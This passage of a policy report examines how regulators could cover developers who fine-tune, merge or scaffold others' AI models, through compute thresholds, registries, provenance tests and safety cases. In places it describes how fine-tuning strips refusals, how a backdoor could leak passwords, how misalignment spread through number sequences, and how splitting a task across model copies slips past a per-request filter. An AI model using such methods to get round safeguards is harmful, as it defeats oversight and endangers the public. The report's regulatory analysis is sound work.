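| Proposed: 10% of 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁴ | 420 billion | 4,000 times |

The firm knows how many parameters the model has. If the original developer has also published the number of training tokens, the firm can estimate how much computation the original training used and should apply the one-third threshold.

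None of these thresholds comes close to covering the firm. The proposed 10% threshold is the strictest of the three. It is fixed, while the EU's threshold rises with the compute used to train the original model, so the gap between them would widen for a larger original model. For a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the EU's one-third threshold would be about 170 times the proposed one.

The full three-question test could easily give a different answer. The original model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so it would be regulated under a regime with the EU's threshold. The firm fine-tuned it to be better at finding software flaws, a skill used in a high-risk domain, so the warning sign about capability is present if the fine-tuning worked well. The firm may also have trained the model to stop refusing requests to analyse malicious code, which would be a knowing change to its safeguards.

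So the firm would probably have to register under the proposal but have no new duties as a model provider in the EU. The difference comes almost entirely from the capability sign, which also makes the proposal's scope hard to predict. Most developers who fine-tune a model for security, chemistry or biology hope to make it significantly better at those subjects. If every success counts, the duties would cover much more than a small group of risky developers. A regulator could narrow the sign by naming particular tests and the scores that would count.

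### Substantial modification of high-risk systems

The AI Act has a separate rule for high-risk systems that doesn't depend on computation. Before such a system goes on the market, it needs a conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the Act's requirements. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), explains how the law treats later changes. CERRE members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among those that gave support or input to the project.

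Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. The modified system counts as new and needs a new assessment. Under Article 25, a third party who makes such a change becomes the provider, as does anyone who gives a system that was not high-risk a new, high-risk purpose.

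CERRE's main example is a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. Its personnel department reconfigures the system to evaluate existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. This is probably a substantial modification. Smaller changes are harder to classify. The department might retrain the system on the latest year's applications, which could slightly shift its accuracy for different demographic groups. Or it might lower the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's settings page, which could change the system's risks without any new code or training.

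How much reassessment a vendor leaves to its customers depends largely on how broadly it wrote the first assessment. A vendor that anticipates many kinds of change does more work at the start, but its customers have less to reassess later.

This rule is hard to apply to general-purpose systems, which usually have no initial conformity assessment or single intended purpose to compare the changed system with. A company that builds a recruiting tool on a chatbot clearly gives it a high-risk purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it doesn't change the model's weights. But an employee in the personnel department might use the company's ordinary chatbot to summarise CVs, and then to compare candidates. CERRE finds it unclear when this becomes a high-risk use. A low threshold would make many ordinary users providers. Agents make the problem worse, because an agent connected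 to a company's systems might carry out high-risk tasks that nobody deliberately assigned to it.

In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE recommends that the guidelines include criteria, a typology of changes and lists of examples. Its typology separates changes to the model from changes to the surrounding system, to safeguards and to human oversight. CERRE cites the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, as a possible template. Under that draft, the question is whether a software update opens new routes of attack or makes a known risk more likely or more serious.

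The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk duties. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. These dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready. In general, a system on the market before the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A modification could therefore bring an old system under the high-risk rules for the first time.

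### American state laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. As enacted in 2025, it counts later fine-tuning and other material modifications toward that total. But whether a company is a frontier developer depends on how much computation it has itself used or intends to use, so one that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model doesn't seem to qualify. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenues above $500 million. The security firm would be outside the law in any case, since even its original model falls short of 10²⁶ operations.

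The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also covered some models made by distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law, so it probably treats fine-tuned models similarly.

SB 1047, the Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, dealt with downstream developers more explicitly. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and become responsible for it. With less computation, the result would have remained a "derivative" of the original developer's model. The EU later took a similar approach. The security firm's fine-tuning used about 125,000 times less computation than the bill's threshold.

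### Hard cases

The main weakness of computation as a criterion is that fine-tuning can strip a model's safeguards with very little of it. Guo and colleagues made refusals collapse by training on 100 harmless examples. If each example had 500 tokens, the same training on the security firm's model would take 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or one hundred-millionth of the EU's one-third threshold. The safeguards question in the proposed test handles this case much better, provided the developer knew it was removing safeguards. Someone who strips safeguards to cause harm is unlikely to register, so in that case the duty matters mainly because it gives a regulator grounds to act before anyone is injured.

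EU law treats one kind of modification that takes little computation differently. The Digital Omnibus bans placing on the market AI systems intended to create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Mondaq's update, the ban also covers systems without reasonable measures to prevent such use, and providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The ban applies however little computation a modification uses. The rule can be this simple because the harmful purpose is easy to describe, which is less true of finding software flaws.

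A developer that never tests its model, and so never learns that the safeguards have weakened, has not altered them "intentionally or knowingly". The question about other reasons may also cover this developer, depending on which wording a legislator adopts. Williams and colleagues phrase the question in terms of what the developer has reason to believe, but their explanation is broader and covers anyone whose modification could have raised risk to an unacceptable level.

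On the narrower reading, a careful developer who ran a refusal test and found a problem would be covered, while a careless one who never ran the test would not, so developers would have a reason not to test. But the research on fine-tuning is public, and a regulator could argue that it gives every developer reason to believe that even harmless training might weaken refusals, which would extend the duties to almost everyone who fine-tunes a regulated model. A compromise would be to require a short, standard test before and after each modification and to treat a developer who skips it as if it knew the result. This would put a small burden on many developers in order to find the few who need a larger one. The EU's rule on substantial modification avoids the problem because it depends on the effect of the change, regardless of what the modifier knew, though a modifier could then become a provider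 without realising it.

A series of small modifications can also escape the duties. Suppose four developers each modify the previous one's model, using 30% of the computation that had gone into the model they received. None of them reaches the one-third threshold, yet the last model has had about 2.9 (1.3⁴) times as much training computation as the first. If the rule instead measures each change against the first model in the chain, the second developer's share is 39%, which exceeds the threshold. The Commission's guidelines don't say which comparison to make, or whether a single developer must add up its own successive modifications. The proposed threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP has the same gap, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could stop training just below such a limit.

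Safeguards can erode in the same way, as successive developers each reduce refusals by an amount too small to call significant. The natural remedy is to compare each new version with the last assessed version. The substantial-modification rule already works this way for high-risk systems, by referring back to the initial conformity assessment. But a developer modifying a model several generations away from the original may not have access to the assessed version or even know which one it was.

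Scaffolding alone involves no training, so it cannot reach a training-compute threshold, however large its compute-equivalent gain. The European Commission treats someone who builds a system around another company's model as the provider of the system, not of the model. That developer has the Act's duties for systems, which are demanding only if the system is high-risk. CERRE includes agent scaffolding among the changes that could count as a substantial modification, but only for high-risk systems.

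The proposed test could cover scaffolding through the warning sign about capability. Higher running costs might help identify scaffolding, since agents tend to cost much more to run than the plain model. But a cheap connection to laboratory equipment could be far more dangerous than an expensive agent that books travel. To include scaffolding, a regulator would have to test the whole system on dangerous tasks, with its tools attached, and compare the results with what the original developer had tested.

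## What a developer would register and how it could be checked

The first duty, registration, requires a developer to make an entry in a public authority's record and to update that entry when the facts change.

Notification is a single message telling the authority that something has happened, such as a training run passing a threshold. Documentation stays with the developer, who hands it over if the authority asks. A licence permits a kind of activity, while approval permits one particular product, usually after an examination. A developer applying for either has to wait for a decision, but one who only has to register can proceed once the entry is complete.

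Williams and colleagues don't say how much detail developers should give about the original model, the modifications and the intended use, and a vague entry would be close to useless. The duty to register falls on the developer, but these details all concern a model, so a firm that makes ten covered modifications would presumably need one entry for itself and one for each of the ten resulting models.

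### Identifying the original model

The register has to record which weights the downstream developer started from, because a safety case rests on tests of particular weights. A name such as "Llama 3.1" isn't precise enough, since original developers often release several versions under similar names. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes earlier findings that developers on Hugging Face derive a vast proportion of models from a small set of base designs, without consistent version numbers or records of descent. Williams and colleagues suggest voluntary guidance on clear versioning for original developers, partly to help regulators trace models.

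EU law doesn't solve the problem, because it uses a deliberately broad notion of a model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, everything a provider does to a model after the main training run starts is part of the same model's lifecycle, so one legal model can have many sets of weights.

For open-weight models, the easiest remedy is a cryptographic hash, a fixed-length string that a standard program computes from a file. With SHA-256, a common choice, the string has 64 characters. Identical files give the same hash, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. At two bytes per weight, the security firm's original model would take up 800 gigabytes spread over many files, so the entry would list a hash for each file. Hugging Face already stores a similar hash, called a commit hash, which identifies one saved state of a model's files. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI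 Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) collected these hashes along with each model's author, dates, licence and base model.

A customer that fine-tunes a model through an API can't hash the weights. It would have to give the provider's identifier for the dated model version and the ID of its fine-tuning job, and the provider would have to confirm both.

Many downstream developers start from a model that someone else has already modified, so the entry needs to name the immediate parent as well as the regulated model further up the chain. A merge needs an entry for every parent.

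### Describing the modification

The description should state whether the developer changed the weights, the surrounding software or both. For fine-tuning, it would state whether the developer trained all the weights or an adapter, and whether the training was meant to change what the model refuses. For scaffolding, it would list the tools the model can use and what it can do with them without a person's approval.

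Training data is harder to describe usefully. When GPT-4.1 passed on its misalignment to another model through sequences of numbers, "sequences of numbers" would have been an accurate entry, but the regulator could not have seen the danger from it. The description is probably most valuable later, when an investigator is tracing the source of a fault. A registered hash of the dataset would let the investigator check that the developer hasn't replaced it since.

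The results of a short refusal test before and after the modification would be a better guide to risk. Williams and colleagues leave these results out of the particulars, presumably because they belong with the safety case.

Computation is the easiest item to state. A developer can estimate it from the number of parameters and the number of tokens. The entry should give both numbers along with the estimate so that others can check the calculation.

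### Intended users and uses

A useful entry states who will use the model, which tasks they will use it for and how they will access it. It should be specific enough for an inspector to check whether it is true. "Cyber security" is too vague, because it would accurately describe the security firm's purpose but a criminal gang could use the same words.

The most important fact to register under this heading is whether the developer will publish the weights. Once the weights are public, anyone can use the model for anything, and the stated purpose describes only the developer's own plans.

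A specimen entry for the security firm, with some more invented details, might look like this:

| Item | Entry | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Legal name, company number, country | Public |
| Contact | An engineer who can take the model offline, with a number that someone answers at night | Authority |
| Original model | Full name and version; 400 billion parameters; hashes of all weight files | Public |
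| Immediate parent | The original model itself | Public |
| Method | Fine-tuning of all weights, one pass through the data | Public |
| Data | 100 million tokens, of which 70 million come from public reports of software flaws and 30 million from the firm's own audits; hash of the dataset | Size public, the rest for the authority |
| Computation | 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens | Public |
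| Safeguards | Model now analyses malicious code that the original refuses to discuss | Authority |
| Tools | Can run code on an isolated test machine; no internet access | Authority |
| Modified model | Hashes of all weight files; date of first use | Public |
| Users | 40 analysts whom the firm employs | Authority |
| Use | Finding flaws in clients' software with their written consent | Public |
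| Release | None; the weights stay on the firm's closed network | Public |
| Safety case | Relies on the restricted environment; reference number of the full argument | Reference number public |

The firm should already know everything in this entry. The third column reflects both the benefits and the risks of making the register public. Publishing the hashes lets a customer, a hub or a journalist check whether a particular file is registered, without revealing anything about the weights. But a public list of models that no longer refuse particular kinds of request would help attackers find them, at least where the weights can be downloaded. Publishing details of the data could also expose trade secrets and clients.

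### When to register

Registering before the modification would give the authority the most warning, but a developer whose model turns out surprisingly capable could not have known in advance that the duties would apply. Early registration would also fill the register with discarded versions, making it harder to use, because fine-tuning involves many failed attempts. Vishnubhotla and colleagues, for example, compared several versions of each model before choosing one.

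A better general deadline for registration is before the model's first real use. A deadline tied to release would not cover the security firm, which never releases anything but could still do harm with its model. Anyone who intends to publish weights should have to register before publication, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. A developer who discovers later that the duties apply needs a separate deadline, counted from the day it finds out.

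Updates are harder to arrange, because a company that retrains its model every week would produce 52 entries a year if it had to register every change. An authority could instead ask for an update only when the developer switches to a new original model, changes what the model refuses to do, adds tools, opens the model to a new group of users or publishes the weights. The developer would keep its own log of smaller changes, with a hash for each version, so that an investigator could work out which version was running on a given day.

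### The EU's notification and database

Article 52 of the AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once the model's training computation passes 10²⁵ FLOP or it becomes known that it will. Companies plan and reserve computing power for large training runs well ahead, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main run begins and to notify it then if the estimate is above the threshold. A provider whose estimate is lower must keep monitoring its use of computation throughout the model's life.

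The notification gives the amount of computation to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and explains how the provider estimated it. A provider can argue in the same notification that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The guidelines strongly advise such a provider to add information about the model's design, data, training methods and expected use of tools. If the Commission accepts the argument, the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially. A provider that never notifies the Commission risks a fine. The Commission can also designate the model as one with systemic risk, and the provider's duties then date back to when the model qualified.

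A modifier who has to send this notification needs to give only part of the information in the proposal's second item. The guidelines don't require a hash or a description of the training data or intended users.

Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems, such as those used for recruitment and credit scoring, will have to register themselves and their systems in a database before putting the systems on the market. An entry includes contact details, the system's intended purpose, a short description of its inputs and operating logic, and whether it is still on sale. Most of the database will be public, but the section for policing, migration and border control will be restricted. The Act's list of required information does not include the foundation model a system is built on. If someone found a serious fault in that model, the authorities couldn't use the database to find every high-risk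 system that depends on it.

### China's two-level scheme

China already records that link. Its interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require assessment and registration for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. There are two procedures. A generative AI service goes through a national filing, while an application that directly calls a model someone has already filed only has to register with the local branch of the internet regulator. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the regulator's latest notice, gives the totals at the end of October. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en* (2026) has the figures for August, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) those for the end of 2025:

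| Date | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The number of registered applications more than doubled in ten months. As ABC Color points out, neither column counts models or companies.

An application must display the name and filing number of the model it uses, either prominently or on its product page. Anyone can therefore trace a registered application to a filed model, and a similar rule would be easy to add to a register of modifications.

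In other respects, the Chinese scheme covers a different group from the proposed duties. Its lighter procedure is for companies that call a filed model directly. Many of them use the model unchanged, so the proposal wouldn't cover them. The notice doesn't mention developers who fine-tune a filed model, though a company that changes the weights presumably needs its own filing.

The notice also suggests that entries don't closely track changes to models. In September and October 2026, only one service changed its filed details, although more than 1,100 services were on file at the start of September. Companies must have updated many more than one model in those two months.

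Some Chinese duties also apply to companies further up the supply chain, as 解, 任 and 周 explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a law firm's overview. Since January 2023, the rules on "deep synthesis", which covers generated text, speech, images and video, have required algorithm filings from companies that provide technical support as well as those that run the service. The condition is again that the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people.

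### New York and proposals for national registries

New York's RAISE Act, as amended after the governor signed it, appears to require large frontier developers to identify themselves to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The resulting register of companies would help the state contact the handful of firms that train the most powerful models, but it would not include the security firm.

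Published proposals for national registries have also concentrated on original developers. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed that governments collect the architecture and size of frontier models and the computation and data used to train them. It proposed enforcing registration mainly by requiring third parties to use only registered models, and secondarily through fines. This requirement would suit modified models quite well, because a hospital or a bank can ask for a model's registration number, and a developer who needs such customers has a strong reason to register. It would do little about a model that its developer gives away to anonymous users.

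### How many models a regulator would have to search

A regulator looking for missing entries would probably begin with public hubs. Hugging Face hosted about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). Uploaders can name a model's parent, but the field is optional and nobody verifies it.

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that, of 1,922,385 models, 29.6% had a base model listed and 7.1% had a training dataset listed. If the first proportion still held in July, about 860,000 repositories had a base model listed and two million did not. Many of those two million are presumably original models, experiments or abandoned uploads, so the second figure isn't an estimate of hidden modifications. Existing metadata is also unreliable. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million models in which 96% had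 at least one important field missing or wrong.

Of these models, the regulator would only need to examine descendants of regulated models, and few models are regulated. It could start with repositories that list one as a parent or whose models have the same number and shape of layers as a regulated model. Checking the most popular repositories first would cover most of the actual use.

Modifications that are not published on a hub are harder to find. The provider of a closed model knows which customers have fine-tuned it and could report them. Nobody has a comparable list of companies that download a model and modify it on their own computers.

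### Testing which model another derives from

A regulator can check a declared hash by computing it again from the developer's files. If the hashes match, the files are the ones on the register. A mismatch doesn't prove that the weights differ, because saving the same weights in a different format also changes the hash. The regulator needs a statistical test to find out whether two different files are related.

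Tests that compare weights work because fine-tuning usually changes each weight very little. *modelDNA*, a tool by Bin Adil and Aamir, samples weights at the same positions in two models and measures how closely they agree. A compressed copy of Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, had a similarity of 0.998 to the original and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool combines this measure with three others, such as how widely the weights vary from layer to layer, to estimate the probability that one model descends from the other. It reports descent only if that probability is 0.90 or above.

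Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 13 models whose parents were known from the developers' own documents, and it identified the right parent for all 13. The highest score among 107 wrong pairings was 0.66, below the 0.90 cutoff. If the pairings were independent, zero errors in 107 would still be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2.8%.

The tool reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model with 7 billion parameters and takes about two minutes. At that speed, searching all 2.9 million repositories would take one computer 11 years, or a hundred computers six weeks. Larger models would take longer, but a search on this scale is possible.

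Other work has examined situations in which such tests might fail:

- **More training.** *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) tested descendants of Llama 2 whose developers had trained them on between 5 million and 500 billion further tokens. For the lightest, a finance model, the probability of so close a match by chance was about 10⁻⁴¹. The security firm's 100 million tokens are near the lower end of the range.
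- **Similar but unrelated models.** *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes two models with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. The test didn't mistake them for relatives, which matters a great deal to a developer who has honestly trained a similar model from scratch.
- **Merges.** The developer of Monarch-7B had published the proportions of its three parents as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. Bin Adil and Aamir estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291 from the sampled weights alone. A regulator could check a declared merge in the same way, provided it knew which parents to consider.

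Identifying the exact version is harder. Versions 0.1 and 0.3 of Mistral 7B are so similar that a fine-tune can match both, in which case *modelDNA* reports a tie. A safety case may apply to one version but not the other, so the test can't replace the declared hash.

Checking how much someone modified a model is harder still. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, compared more than 110 pairs of models. Existing methods recognised pairs with a common base, but were poor at distinguishing models of different sizes in the same series from unrelated models. Their own method also detected differences in the amount of fine-tuning data and the type of training. It is still some way from estimating how many tokens a developer used, but it might eventually expose a badly wrong register entry.

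### Tests without the weights

If a developer offers a model only through an API, the tester has to rely on its answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, designed a test for this situation. The tester sends the same random prompts to the suspect model, the possible parent and a set of unrelated control models. The prompts avoid well-known phrases that any model would complete in the same way. For each prompt the tester looks only at the first token of the answer and computes:

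similarity = prompts on which both models give the same first token / all prompts

The tester concludes that the suspect derives from the possible parent only if the suspect is significantly more similar to it than to any control model. Because this involves many comparisons, the tester requires stronger evidence from each one, to keep the overall chance of a false finding by luck at 5% or less. That limit doesn't cover false findings with other causes. For example, two medical models that different companies trained on the same textbooks might agree unusually often without being related.

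On collections totalling over 600 models from Hugging Face, all with 4 billion parameters or fewer, 90–95% of the test's positive findings were correct, and it found 80–90% of the true descendants. The first figure would probably be lower for a regulator, because descendants would make up a smaller share of the models tested. In the larger collection, 383 of the 531 models were descendants of another model in it. Suppose a regulator tests 10,000 models, of which 200 secretly derive from a regulated one. If the test finds 85% of these, it catches 170 and misses 30. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,800, it produces 98 false positives, and only 63% of the flagged models are descendants. A positive result would justify asking the developer for its weights or training records, but not imposing a fine.

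A regulator can also ask for a short list of possible parent models instead of a single answer. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a method that produces such a list with a controlled error rate. When 50 candidates included two true relatives, the list included both 96% of the time and contained 2.1 models on average.

Most of this research is about people who hide a model's origin to avoid paying for it or crediting its developer. The safety-case duty would also give developers a reason to claim a false origin. A developer whose model descends from a poorly tested one could register a well-tested parent and rely on that parent's safety case. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) treats rejecting false claims as a separate problem, in which the verifier has to tell a direct parent from a more distant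 relative. This distinction matters for the register because the safeguards might have been lost in an undeclared model between the declared parent and the registered model.

A determined developer can defeat many of these tests. They can defeat direct comparison by rearranging the weights without changing the model's answers, though a measure that ignores such rearrangements may still work. *modelDNA* found no match for SOLAR, whose developer had extended a 32-layer model to 48 layers. Distillation leaves no trace in the weights because the new model learns only from the old one's outputs. Nikolić and colleagues assume that the developer isn't trying to evade their test.

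A public dispute in 2025 shows why an official tester might help. An anonymous group reported that a measure of the weights in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE correlated at 0.927 with the same measure in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied that its model derived from Qwen. The analysis then disappeared from the internet, and according to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party could repeat it. An authority with its own reference collection could have repeated the analysis and demanded the training records.

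### Hubs, cloud hosts and developers out of reach

A hub is a convenient place to check registration because a developer who wants an audience has to upload there. When someone uploads a descendant of a regulated model, the hub could ask for a registration number or a statement that none is needed. It could also run a weight test on popular models that name no parent. Current EU law does not place the provider's duties on the hub, since the Commission's guidelines treat the person who uploads a model as its provider. Williams and colleagues leave open whether hubs and hosting companies should have duties of their own.

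Cloud companies know who pays for their computers, but they can learn little about what a customer is doing from how much computing the customer uses. One chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would need about 170 hours for the security firm's fine-tuning, so a hundred such chips could finish in under two hours. Cloud companies run jobs of that size all day. A company could ask customers whether they are modifying a regulated model and keep identity records for investigators. To find out without asking, it would have to inspect customers' files, and many customers chose a private server to avoid that.

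Some developers will remain anonymous. A hub account may be traceable only to an email address, and removing the original upload achieves little once others have copied the weights. If a hub verified the identity of everyone who uploads a descendant of a regulated model, fewer developers would be anonymous, but some uploads would move to file-sharing networks.

Regulators can more easily enforce rules against foreign developers who want to sell in their market. The AI Act requires a provider of general-purpose models outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it before placing a model on the market. This also applies to modifiers who become providers, but open-source models without systemic risk are exempt. A register of modifications could apply the same rule to companies, but it would give regulators little leverage over a hobbyist abroad who sells nothing in Europe.

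### If only the honest register

Since criminals won't fill in the form, a register might seem to collect information about exactly the people who least need watching.

China's experience suggests that many developers who failed to register would be mistaken rather than dishonest. In December 2026 the Ministry of Public Security's cyber security bureau reported on that year's inspections, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题*. More than two years after the scheme began, many companies still believed that the filing for the underlying model covered the products they had built on it. The bureau says these companies provide a service themselves and must register and assess it separately. A reminder on a model's download page would reach such developers, who would probably comply if they knew about the duty.

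The inspections also show that a register can be useful even if it's inaccurate, because the police used it as a list of companies to visit. All the companies they inspected ran filed or registered services, and they found problems with the sources, labelling or use of training data at more than 60% of them. The bureau says that filing is an admission procedure and doesn't prove safety.

An accurate entry is most valuable when something goes wrong with the original model. Suppose researchers find a hidden instruction in the weights that makes the model leak passwords. Nikolić and colleagues cite this kind of discovery as a reason to trace a model's descent, because every fine-tuned copy may have the same fault. With a register, the authority could search for the original model's hash and telephone the security firm that evening, instead of having to publish a warning and hope the firm read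 it.

Failing to register would also be a fairly easy offence to prove. To show that a modification made a model unacceptably dangerous, a prosecutor would need expert evidence about what the model can do and what the original could already do. To prove a failure to register, the prosecutor would need to show that the model derives from a regulated one, that the developer was within the scope of the duty and that the register has no entry. Searching the register takes seconds, and a test of descent will often be convincing if the prosecutor has the weights. If the duty depends on the developer's knowledge, that is harder to prove, but people who remove refusals often advertise the fact, for instance by putting "uncensored" in the model's name.

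A person who strips the safeguards from a downloaded model and runs it at home leaves none of this evidence, so the police will learn of the model only while investigating another crime, if at all. If they do seize the computer, the person can be charged with failing to register the model, even when nobody can show what part it played in the other crime.

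## What a safety case contains and which parts a modification affects

A downstream developer can rely on the original safety case only for the parts of the argument that still hold after its modification. To identify them, it has to examine each component of the case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes four components: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. A safety case starts by presuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to show otherwise. Good test results don't show that the system is safe without an explanation of why they are enough, and neither does a list of recommended practices that the developer followed.

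### From the top claim to the evidence

The top claim of a safety case comes from its objective. In a sample case by Buhl and colleagues, the top claim is that the system does not pose unacceptable risk. For illustration, they set the limit at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Such a probability is very hard to estimate for a language model. They expect that early cases may use vaguer objectives, or stand-ins such as staying below a certain score on tests of dangerous abilities.

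In the argument, the developer breaks the top claim into sub-claims that together imply it, and keeps going until each sub-claim is small enough to test. For example, "The model can't help anyone build a biological weapon" is too broad to test, so the developer might use a sub-claim such as "The model answers fewer than half of these laboratory questions correctly." The developer then has to explain why a model with such a score would be little help to an attacker. The evidence for the smallest sub-claims can include test results, expert judgement, forecasts of how much the model might improve, and documents such as an incident response plan.

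The scope sets out the conditions under which the argument holds. It describes the system and its context, including who has access and whether the weights are public. It also states assumptions, such as that a filter withstands attempts to bypass it, and may give an expiry date. Buhl and colleagues want the scope to list which later changes the case already allows for and which would require an updated case. Their sample has a buffer for one year of expected improvement from prompting and scaffolding, and another for further training with over 10% of the original computation. Once a change exceeds the buffers, the developer must prepare a new case.

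A downstream developer should read that list first, but a buffer expressed in computation can be misleading. Ten percent of the computation behind the security firm's original model is 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 15,000 times what the firm used for fine-tuning, so the buffer technically covers the firm. But fine-tuning on 100 million tokens aimed at a single skill could improve that skill by more than the buffer was meant to allow. A limit on test scores would be more useful to the firm. For instance, the safety case could hold as long as the model solves fewer than 40% of a named set of hacking problems.

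The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, studies safety cases. Its paper *Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, argues that safety cases can help to demonstrate a model's safety to decision-makers, and lists open questions about how to apply them. Other researchers at the institute have drafted templates, including one for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities.

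*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises that template from the standpoint of traditional safety engineering. One of the template's claims, that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, rests directly on evidence, with no argument linking the two. That argument would explain why the tests were sufficient. Without it, nobody can work out whether they are still sufficient after the model is modified.

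### What developers produce now

OpenAI has made safety cases part of its process. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, use by the company's staff, and release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. At each stage, OpenAI judges whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. During research, it relies heavily on monitoring and sandboxes (isolated computing environments) because it is less certain how the model will behave. Later, it depends more on the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend) and on controls in the surrounding system.

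Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had been more tentative. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Its first set of guidelines covers only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines include checking training data by hand, tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, and keeping tamper-proof records of agents' actions. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought the guidelines would be a great advance on current practice if OpenAI fully implemented them, though perhaps still not enough.

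Older company policies contain similar arguments in a less explicit form. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets capability thresholds. When a model reaches the "High" threshold, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the associated risks before deployment, and at "Critical" it must also have safeguards during development. In effect, the company is arguing that a model below the thresholds can't do enough harm to need these safeguards, and that safeguards prevent the harm a model above them could do.

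The 2025 version also covered models that OpenAI updates without full retraining. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported that OpenAI planned to use automated tests for these models, supplemented by in-depth reviews. This amounts to a modification rule for the company's own models. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

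Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind also include safety cases in their safety frameworks. In all these examples, the original developer assesses its own model. Buhl and colleagues wrote for companies that train complete systems and explicitly excluded companies that build on those systems, so a downstream developer has few examples to follow.

### What each kind of argument assumes

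Buhl and colleagues distinguish four ways to argue that a model won't cause serious harm: the model is unable to, control measures prevent the harm, the model is trustworthy, or other AI systems have verified that it is safe. There are no well-established methods for supporting the last argument. Control measures include safeguards and limits on the setting in which the model is used, and a modification can undermine the two in different ways.

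Early safety cases will probably argue that the model lacks dangerous skills, because researchers have had the most practice at testing for them. These inability arguments depend on the tests having brought out the best performance that anyone could get from the model. Fine-tuning can add skills that the model didn't have when the original developer tested it. Scaffolding doesn't change the weights, so the old scores remain accurate for the model without tools, but they don't apply to the scaffolded system, which may be able to search the web, run code and try again after a mistake. Inability arguments will become rarer as models improve, and downstream developers will then start from cases that depend on less established methods.

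Some safeguards, such as trained refusals, are in the model's weights, and fine-tuning can weaken them by accident. Others, such as filters and account checks, usually run on the provider's computers, so they can survive fine-tuning through an API, but a downloaded model comes without them. Scaffolding can defeat a filter that is still running. For example, if it splits a task among ten copies of a model and the filter examines one request at a time, every request may look harmless. This breaks the assumption that the filter receives enough of the task to recognise it.

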